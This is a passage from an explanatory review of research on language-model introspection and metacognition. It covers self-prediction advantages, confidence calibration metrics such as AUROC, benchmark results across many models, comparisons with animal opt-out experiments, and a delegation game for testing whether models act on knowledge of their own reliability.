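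In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called cross-prediction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own answers, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers, and tested both models on Llama's behaviour in kinds of task that neither had seen in training. If Llama's predictions depended only on the training examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well, since it was the more capable model.

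The questions are about a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model asked for its exact output could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the prompt. To give the second character, it has to do something further with the answer. Binder and colleagues also didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

| Whose behaviour | Llama 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
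|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. A shortage of examples for the outside model can't explain it either, at least in the case that Binder and colleagues checked, where GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. They also considered whether the models knew more about themselves from the start, but before this training the models' self-predictions were hardly better than always guessing the most common behaviour.

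However, the advantage was limited to simple behaviour. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did. No model did better than always guessing the most common behaviour when predicting certain properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% correct against 74.5%). Training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

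#### A stricter definition of introspection

Researchers disagree about how much a model has to show before its reports count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan proposed a lightweight standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Under this standard, a self-report has to give insight into how the model works internally, based on the model's internal activity at the time, but the model doesn't need any special advantage over observers.

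Song and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). They define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Models judged the temperature behind their own text no better than other models did, and none did better than chance. Song and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on what high-temperature and low-temperature text generally looks like.

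A model is unlikely to have privileged access to its temperature, though, because the sampling program normally applies temperature after the network has computed its probabilities. The network can therefore learn the setting only from the text already produced. The experiment shows that a report about an internal setting can look introspective when it isn't, but it reveals little about whether a model can predict its own answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be able to introspect, and they cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access after fine-tuning.

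The limit on computation is necessary because an outsider with unlimited resources could copy the model and run it. Applied literally, the limit is also a problem for Binder and colleagues' result, because anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and read the second character, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama for a prediction. Cross-prediction shows that Llama has an advantage over a different model trained on its behaviour, but not over an observer who can run Llama.

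### Later tests of the advantage

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models they had trained to estimate how often edits change an answer. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen scored 0.129 and GPT-OSS 0.067; on GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS scored 0.125 and Qwen 0.085. But when they paired Qwen with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen could outperform Llama at predicting Llama's own behaviour. Llama was a much weaker predictor before training, which may have hidden an advantage at predicting itself. Still, a model's overall ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

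*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that arises in realistic conversations. A program runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigating model picks out unexpected responses. The investigating model then edits the prompts to find out what causes each response, running the original model again after every edit.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). For inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigating model renamed the parameters *a* and *b* and left the calculation unchanged. The original names had evidently misled it, which a person reading Gemma's first answer might not guess. The experiment gives a definite result to test predictions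 against.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into true-or-false claims that an edit would substantially change a behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible too, because the investigating model had selected each edit as promising enough to test.

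They then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about themselves. Each model saw its own earlier conversation followed by a claim. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including conversations from a source they hadn't seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and did about as well without any training on these claims. Each trained model scored within 0.03 of Opus on a measure of how well a predictor ranks true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

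The models also improved on questions about hints, such as whether they would still give the same answer if the user hadn't stated an opinion. Their errors show why accuracy alone isn't enough. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that removing the hint would change its answer. The larger model almost never said this when the hint was a user's opinion, and even after training it recognised only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer.

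To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model predicting itself.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the training data outdated. To avoid this, Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. This version predicted its behaviour no better, so outdated training data probably wasn't what limited the model's accuracy.

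The evidence is still mixed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did find privileged access on questions about hints, using the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that with behaviour this varied, a model may need many more examples to learn its general patterns before any private information can help. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also describes privileged access as debated, and its results neither support it nor rule it out in models without fine-tuning.

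A model's explanations can help an observer predict its behaviour even when they contain no private information. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and language models predict another model's answers to altered questions, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations helped both groups, and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predicting model and about 15 for a stronger one. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, often because they contained specific but false claims about what would change the behaviour.

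### Predicting an answer by simulating it

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by first producing it internally, which they call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Some layers of the network might compute the continuation "Fuji", and later layers might extract the "u". Another model trying to predict the first model's answer can run the same procedure, but it gets its own continuation, which may be a different mountain.

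Three of their results fit this idea. Models failed to predict several properties of long outputs, and a network can't work through a whole film review before producing the first word of its prediction.

Their predictions also reflected how likely different answers were, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect prediction of the second character assigns 70% probability to "a". In such a test, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o had an error of 21.3 points when predicting Llama.

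Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o, already trained to predict itself, on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no self-prediction questions. On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model predicts itself by simulating its own answers, its predictions would change along with its behaviour, whereas a stored description of its habits would probably have gone out of date. These results don't identify the mechanism directly, because Binder and colleagues didn't examine what happened inside the network. They present self-simulation as speculation.

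Self-simulation could also explain why the advantage seems less reliable when the question is about an edit, since the model would have to simulate its answers to both prompts and compare them. In the problem about Grace and Alex, the prediction question also shows both versions side by side, which may make the false note easier to dismiss than when the model is solving the problem. The simulation would then run under different conditions from the behaviour it should predict.

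#### Whether simulation counts as a self-model

One reason to doubt that self-simulation shows a self-model is that it doesn't require any stored information about the model. A calculator can find out whether 7 × 8 is even by computing 56, and nobody would say it has a model of itself. But every working calculator gets 56, so the result isn't specific to any one of them. Llama's continuation may differ from GPT-4o's, and to answer correctly Llama has to treat "Fuji" as what it would output, not as a fact about mountains.

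Self-simulation therefore fits the definition of a self-model in a narrow way. During the computation, the network contains information about what it would do with one prompt and uses it to make a prediction. This information is fairly accurate for short answers and seems to update when the behaviour changes. It is unknown whether it also guides behaviour, because the model only made predictions in these experiments and never faced a decision that depended on them.

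A model could also gain a self-model from training without privileged access, much as it could by looking up its own record. For example, Gemma might learn that parameter names mislead it, which would be useful information about itself if it were specific to Gemma. But Opus judged the claims about the Qwen models about as well as the trained Qwen models did, which suggests that much of what the Qwen models learned applies to language models in general.

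Simulation is also limited because an agent can predict its output without knowing whether that output is correct. For example, an agent that reads invoices might correctly predict that it will read a smudged total as 1,480, but whether 1,480 is right depends on the invoice. To know when to ask for help, the agent needs some sign of how reliable its reading is.

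## Does confidence track what a model knows?

Judging how reliable an answer is and acting on that judgement are separate steps. In an influential account of memory, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) called the judging "monitoring" and the acting "control". They divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, such as recalling a date, and a meta-level, which tracks how the task is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control sends instructions back down, such as to keep searching or give up.

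Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A student who hands in an answer she knows is a guess is monitoring without control. If she instead crosses out every third answer, however sure she is of it, she is exercising control without monitoring. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) therefore scores the two separately, measuring monitoring by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and control by looking at when the model answers and when it abstains. Most research on language models has focused on monitoring, and on single answers, according to *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026).

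### Scoring confidence

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A always says it is 70% sure. Model B says only "high" or "low":

| Model B's confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Low | 10 | 25 |

The usual measure of calibration is **calibration error**. An evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Model A has a single group with no gap, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

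Model B's calibration error depends on what probabilities its words stand for. If "high" means 99% and "low" means 60%, the error is about 15 percentage points, because the true rates are 92% and 29%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of models to show that the less useful one can have the lower calibration error. A user can easily correct for Model B's error by reading "high" as 92% and "low" as 29%, but no relabelling would make Model A's confidence useful.

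**AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a measure of metacognitive sensitivity. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 60 × 25 = 1,500 of them, and 60 × 5 + 10 × 25 = 550 are ties:

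AUROC = (1,500 + 550/2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.85

AUROC uses only the order of the confidence ratings, so it corrects for general overconfidence or underconfidence, but not for how well the model can do the task. For example, when someone with good hearing judges whether a faint tone was played, most of her mistakes come when the evidence is weak, and she can easily mark those answers as doubtful. With poorer hearing, she would have a lower AUROC even if she monitored the evidence equally well.

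Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for such tasks, offers a correction. *d′* measures how well she tells tone from silence. **Meta-*d′*** is the *d′* an ideal observer would need to produce her pattern of confidence. If *d′* is 2 and meta-*d′* is 1, the ratio meta-*d′*/*d′* is 0.5. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the evidence behind the decisions. A lower ratio means some of that evidence was lost, and a higher ratio means confidence also reflects further information.

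Meta-*d′* needs a choice between two alternatives, which a model doesn't make when it writes a free answer to a trivia question. Cacioli had used the ratio on such questions and later withdrew those results. Both halves of the ratio came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so it was bound to be near 1. The replacement is a ratio from information theory:

*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

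Here *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Model A scores 0 and Model B about 0.37. Four small open models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the words in their answers. Confidence was most informative for the least accurate of the four and least informative for the most accurate.

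With corrected scores, the models' rankings by accuracy and by informativeness were partly opposed on the first set of questions and not opposed on a second. An earlier version of the paper had reported exactly opposite rankings, but its scoring program had rejected many correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), released in April, has a model answer a two-choice question, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger, and then choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The five main tracks contain 452 questions on learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive functions such as switching between tasks. A sixth track adds 72 questions, for a total of 524, and lets the model ask for a hint or decline before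 answering.

The main score, called the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. If Model B withdrew all its "low" answers, its score would be 25/30 − 10/70, or +69 points. A model that withdraws everything or nothing scores zero.

Among the 20 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average (+39.4 points), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (+31.6). Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of five models that kept nearly every answer, scored −1.0. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right.

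Cacioli suggests that keeping every answer is consistent with monitoring without control, meaning that a model detects its errors but doesn't act on them. Keeping every answer is equally consistent with no monitoring, since it gives no sign that the model detected an error. Withdrawing an answer also had no effect on the task score, so the models had no incentive to do so.

Some of the highest scores are based on very few mistakes. Sonnet scored +93 on the executive track, where it got two of 88 questions wrong (97.7% correct). If the average gives the five tracks equal weight, this track contributes almost half of Sonnet's +39.4.

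*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) re-examines these data, and its second version, from November, corrects several mistakes. The sixth track was unusable. Its grading program compared strings of characters and marked "H₂O" wrong because the answer key had no subscript. Of the track's 168 recorded errors, 83 were correct answers by one count and 73 by a stricter regrading. The program also recorded 71 of DeepSeek-R1's refusals to answer as confident errors, which made R1 look most confident when it was wrong.

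On the other five tracks, the new analysis counts a model's choices to keep or withdraw answers as valid only if they measurably track correctness. Fifteen of the 20 models pass, but the correlations between keeping an answer and being right are modest, from 0.10 to 0.32. R1 fails because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. The analysis leaves the other four undecided. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but 24 errors are too few to show reliably that a model keeps nearly all of them. That takes at least 35 errors, and up to 139 if the model withdraws a few. Half of the questions were enough to reliably reproduce only six of the 20 verdicts.

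The April paper also claimed that the most accurate models tended to be the worst at monitoring. Its own data give little support for this, since accuracy and the withdraw delta correlate at +0.16 across the models. Cacioli later withdrew the outside evidence it cited, the pattern on trivia questions. On six trick questions in the learning track, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, yet kept and bet on all of them.

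### Stated confidence in 33 models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), first released in May, had each of 33 models answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and fall into six subject groups of 250 each.

AUROC ranged from 0.498, about chance, for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. These overall scores are fairly dependable. When Cacioli calculated them on each of two random halves of the questions, the results correlated at 0.87 across models.

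Confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (average AUROC 0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). This pattern held for the models as a group, but individual models' profiles were unreliable, with a split-half correlation of only about 0.16. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on science, but most differences within a model are based on too few errors to interpret.

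A higher AUROC doesn't always mean better monitoring. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older one had got wrong with confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than the older model's. Gemma had mostly stopped making the confident mistakes that lowered its score. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its confidence on those it repeated was 7.9 points lower, which suggests better monitoring.

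The Atlas also shows that a processing error can look like a psychological finding. Its first version reported that GPT-oss-120B's confidence varied widely and barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but the program that read the responses had failed to find a number in 980 of 1,500 cases and entered 50 each time. Excluding those values raised the model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800, though the remaining answers are not a random sample.

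Twenty models took both tests, and their sensitivity on the Battery did not predict their AUROC in the Atlas (rank correlation 0.00). R1, whose withdrawals did not help pick out good answers, scored 0.769 in the Atlas. Three Gemma 3 models passed the Battery's screen, yet their numerical ratings were close to chance. The tests differed in both their questions and the form of response, so it is unclear from this comparison which mattered more. But a claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" needs to specify the questions and the form of response.

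The wording of the question may matter too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. On average, the best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points (out of 100) higher than confidence. This overstates the practical advantage, because the best rating was picked after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the seven options, so the best could never do worse. Still, adding effort ratings to confidence usually improved predictions the most, and effort ratings were less overoptimistic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect genuine self-monitoring.

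### Knowing which questions are hard

A model can get a high AUROC without any information about itself by giving low confidence on questions that are hard for most models, such as the name of a village's mayor in 1911.

Suppose models C and D each answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 60 easy questions right and the same 20 hard ones wrong. Of the other 20, C gets ten right and D gets the other ten right. If both give "high" confidence on the easy questions and "low" on all the rest, each has an AUROC of 0.93. But their ratings are identical, so C's ratings don't distinguish the ten questions that only C gets right from the ten that only D gets right. The generic-subject control addresses the same problem in self-reports about behaviour.

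In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model can judge, question by question, what it in particular can do, without first doing it. They call this ability individuated metacognition. They gave 20 models six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the model judged, yes or no, whether it could answer it.

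For every pair of models, they checked the questions on which one model answered yes and the other answered no. If confidence carries information specific to each model, the one that answered yes should do better on those questions. Their score, a rank correlation, is +1 if the difference in confidence always matches the difference in performance and 0 if the two are unrelated. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked here without the passages), 0.025 on OmniMath (olympiad problems), and 0.072 on MathBench (their name for a set of competition problems).

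Even these small values don't establish self-knowledge. If a weak model always answers "no" and a strong model always answers "yes", their combined answers will agree with the results, although neither model distinguishes between questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

The study also tested whether models share an accurate sense of which questions are difficult. On SQuAD, models as a group tended to be more confident on questions they got right, with a correlation of 0.59. Much of that correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. On questions that divided the models, it was 0.23.

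In a separate test, they asked one model per benchmark (two for SQuAD) for the same judgement 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this confidence with the average judgement of all the models and with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier used features of the question and of the text the model wrote while judging its confidence, such as the text's length and how often "maybe" or "wait" appeared in it. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

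| Benchmark and model | Model's own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
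| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The group average predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence did in six of the seven cases, and almost as well in the other. As in Blandfort and Pawar's study, averaging gives the group an advantage. The classifier's advantage is that it learned from examples of right and wrong answers. Where it did better, the text contained clues to correctness that the final yes or no left out.

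These results are strong evidence against assuming that a model's stated confidence reflects what that particular model knows, but weaker evidence that models lack such self-knowledge. A single yes or no doesn't distinguish "almost certainly" from "just about", and removing the passages probably made some SQuAD questions ambiguous. The models also tend to succeed on the same questions, which leaves fewer differences between them for individual self-knowledge to explain.

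The Atlas doesn't contradict this, because its models rated an answer they had just given, while Moran and Whiting's models made a forecast. Models could also get high AUROCs from shared knowledge of which questions are difficult, as C and D show. All of the Atlas's answers and ratings are public, so researchers could run a more informative test of self-monitoring than another AUROC by checking whether Opus 4.6's own confidence predicts its errors better than other models' confidence does.

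An agent can still benefit from knowing only which questions are hard for models in general. If it asks for help with all of them, it will avoid many errors. But it will ask unnecessarily where it is stronger than most models, and it won't ask for help where it is weaker.

### Solving the problem before judging it

On MathBench, differences in confidence still matched differences in performance when the models were equally accurate. This apparent sign of individuated metacognition, which was missing elsewhere, came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason at length and the other hadn't. Those pairs had a median score of 0.129, while pairs of models of the same type showed no statistically significant effect.

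Moran and Whiting found the explanation in the reasoning text, where such a model solved the problem before saying whether it could. Asked whether it could find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰, for example, it might work out that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat every four steps, arrive at 1 and then say yes. A model without this training had to judge from the question alone.

Whether this counts as metacognition depends on the definition. Moran and Whiting exclude it because they want to know what a model can tell about its abilities without using them. But trying a problem and noticing that the attempt has stalled is a reasonable way to monitor one's thinking, and people do it too. This method takes about as much work as the task itself, so it can't help an agent choose tasks without first attempting them. It also fails when the attempt reaches a wrong answer without stalling.

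To test advance knowledge, an evaluator therefore has to prevent the model from working on the problem, or at least check the reasoning text for a solution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) collects the judgement and the answer in separate conversations. This stops a model from confirming an answer it has already given, but the model can still solve the problem in each conversation.

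### What training on accuracy teaches

If models judge their own accuracy poorly, developers can train them to estimate it. This training could teach self-assessment or only surface cues that stop working when the topic changes. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested ten small open models to find out which.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. Yax and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They fine-tuned each model to predict this number before answering, and read the prediction from its activations with a probe, a simple formula fitted during training. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might train on other branches of medicine and then be tested on ophthalmology.

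Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions reached 0.73 on the held-out topics. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence, rather than from the training.

Many of the models' predictions followed what Yax and colleagues call output consistency, so the correlation of 0.73 may not mean that the models had learned to recognise what they know. Output consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

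On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own performance correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It predicted that it would do well on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The difference seems to depend on how familiar the questions are. The held-out arithmetic problems closely resembled those used in training, while the held-out medical topics were new. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

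So the part that failed on new topics was the more accurate one. Yax and colleagues compare it to what an outsider could learn by watching the model, for example that the model is good at long division. The part that carried over is closer to monitoring, because it concerns how settled the model is on an answer. It also remained when they placed the probe halfway through the network, which suggests the probe wasn't just copying the final output probabilities.

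Predicting consistency still doesn't prove individuated metacognition. Easy questions probably produce settled answers in most models, so a model that predicts its own consistency may again be predicting only shared difficulty. An evaluator would have to check whether each model's predictions fit its own consistency better than they fit other models'. The fine-tuned networks also could no longer answer questions, so an agent would need one version of the model to do the task and another to judge it.

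The remaining weakness, which the Battery's trick questions exposed, is that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues suggest that it may have no internal sign of the difference. If the invoice agent always reads a certain supplier's 7s as 1s, its answers will be consistent, and this kind of training would give it a reason to be confident. It could learn about the mistake only from outside, for instance from a log of corrected invoices.

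## Tests that do not ask the agent to describe itself

Monkeys can't rate their confidence from 0 to 100, so researchers who study animal metacognition give them choices in which they earn the most reward if they can tell what they know. The same approach is useful for language models, which readily produce statements about their confidence. An evaluator can ignore those statements and look at what the model does when a choice has consequences.

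### Monkeys that decline a memory test

In an experiment by Robert Hampton (2001), rhesus monkeys saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to find it among several others. A right answer earned a preferred food and a wrong answer earned nothing. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an arctic fox, summarises the results. The monkeys remembered less after long delays and declined more of those tests. When they could decline, they did well on the tests they took, even after long delays.

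The monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, so confusing pictures couldn't have caused them to decline. On some trials, Hampton showed no picture to remember, and the monkeys declined far more of these. The trials without a choice served as a control, because a monkey that declined at random would do equally well on the tests it chose and the tests it had to take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys remembering the order of images in a list also did better on the tests they chose.

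Smith and colleagues (2003) reviewed a related kind of test, in which the animal judges something it can see or hear. A dolphin had to report whether a tone was high or low, and monkeys had to report whether a box contained many dots or few. A third response let the animal skip the trial. The animals used this option mostly near the boundary between the two categories, where they made the most mistakes. People given similar tasks responded in much the same way.

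### Carruthers's objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2008) argued that none of this requires metacognition. First-order processing, which concerns the task, could produce the same choices without second-order processing, which represents the first-order processing. A faint smell of food attracts a dog less than a strong one, without the dog having to assess its own sense of smell. Similarly, a monkey looking at a borderline box believes only weakly that it contains many dots, and only weakly that it contains few. It therefore expects little food from either response and chooses to skip, without having to represent either belief as weak. In Hampton's experiment, a faint memory would make the test less attractive in the same way.

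A simpler version of the objection is that the monkey may avoid medium-density boxes because they have rarely led to food. Smith's group had already tested this by delaying feedback until the end of a block of trials and then giving the rewards and penalties in a different order. This kept the monkeys from learning which boxes rarely led to food, yet one monkey still skipped the difficult ones. Kornell, Son and Terrace taught monkeys to bet on their answers by choosing between two icons. One gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the other always gave a small reward. Monkeys that had learned to bet on perceptual judgements also bet sensibly on a new memory task, which a habit tied to particular images wouldn't explain.

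Kepecs and colleagues (2008) looked for a confidence signal in the brains of rats. Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours, went left or right to indicate which was stronger, and waited for water. While it waited, the activity of neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex differed between correct and incorrect choices, even when the mixture was the same. The rats were also more likely to give up waiting when this kind of signal indicated low confidence. A rat that had only learned which mixtures less often led to water would treat every trial with a given mixture alike.

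This is good evidence against the reward version, but it doesn't refute Carruthers's more general argument. Kepecs and colleagues showed that confidence could come from how far the perceived smell was from the boundary between smells that signal left and smells that signal right. The same evidence determines the choice, so a first-order process could produce both the choice and the confidence.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar argument about language models. When a model labels a film review as positive, it derives the label from its internal activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the strong sense of the term for a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish this. Researchers would need to find a separable mechanism inside the network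 that fails in its own way, such as by assigning the wrong confidence to a right answer.

An opt-out test can still show that an agent acts on accurate information about its own reliability. That is enough for many practical purposes, whether or not the process is second-order.

### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) adapted opt-out tests for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the team's correct answers.

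Suppose there are 100 questions and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The model gets 90% right on half of the questions and 20% on the other half.

| Questions | Right answers if the model answers | Right answers if it delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that the model is usually right about | 45 | 30 |
| 50 that the model is usually wrong about | 10 | 30 |
| All 100 | 55 | 60 |

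A model that can tell the two halves apart answers the first and delegates the second, for a team score of 45 + 30 = 75. A model without self-knowledge can learn that its teammate is better overall and delegate everything, which scores 60. If it delegates half the questions at random, it averages 57.5.

But a score above 60 doesn't prove self-knowledge. Suppose 50 of the questions look hard to anyone, and the model is usually wrong about 35 of them and usually right about the other 15. It would average 64.5 if it delegated all 50, without using any information about itself.

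The game has four steps:

1. The model answers every question alone, which gives the evaluator a baseline record of what it gets right.
2. The game prompt begins with 50 other questions and shows the model's own answers to them, normally without marks. It also shows which ones the simulated teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's ability.
3. For each new question, the model outputs either an answer or a letter that delegates the question.
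4. Ackerman checks whether the model delegated more of the questions it got wrong at baseline.

He used 447 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The 17 models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without reasoning, came out between February 2024 and August 2025, so the results don't cover today's strongest models.

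To control for surface difficulty, Ackerman removed the effects of a question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human difficulty rating. For models that return token probabilities, he also removed the effect of their estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between delegation decisions and baseline accuracy, called a partial correlation, was about 0.3 at its highest. Newer models tended to score higher, but few models showed a reliable effect on all four sets of questions.

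A correct baseline answer only roughly indicates confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. Where possible, Ackerman also used the entropy of the baseline answer, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as these measures, and the cues weren't always good ones. Several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Some models, especially OpenAI's, were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what always answering or always delegating would have achieved, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. The other models may have had some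 information about their own reliability, but they didn't use it well enough to help the team.

An objection similar to Carruthers's applies here. When a model is unsure, it gives no answer letter much probability, so the letter for delegating may be the most probable even if the model has not assessed its confidence. Ackerman tested this by having the model first output only a decision to answer or delegate, then showing it the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Direct competition between letters therefore does not fully explain the effect, although a first-order signal could still drive the decision.

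Another weakness is that none of the controls uses other models' results on the same questions. Moran and Whiting found that models' average judgement often predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did. If a model delegates the questions that most models get wrong, Ackerman's estimate of human difficulty may control for only part of that shared knowledge. He does show that models' delegation decisions are more closely related to entropy, and less to surface cues, than their stated confidence is. The game is therefore an improvement on asking models about their confidence, but it doesn't yet show that the information they use is specific to each model.

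### Changing confidence to see whether the choice changes

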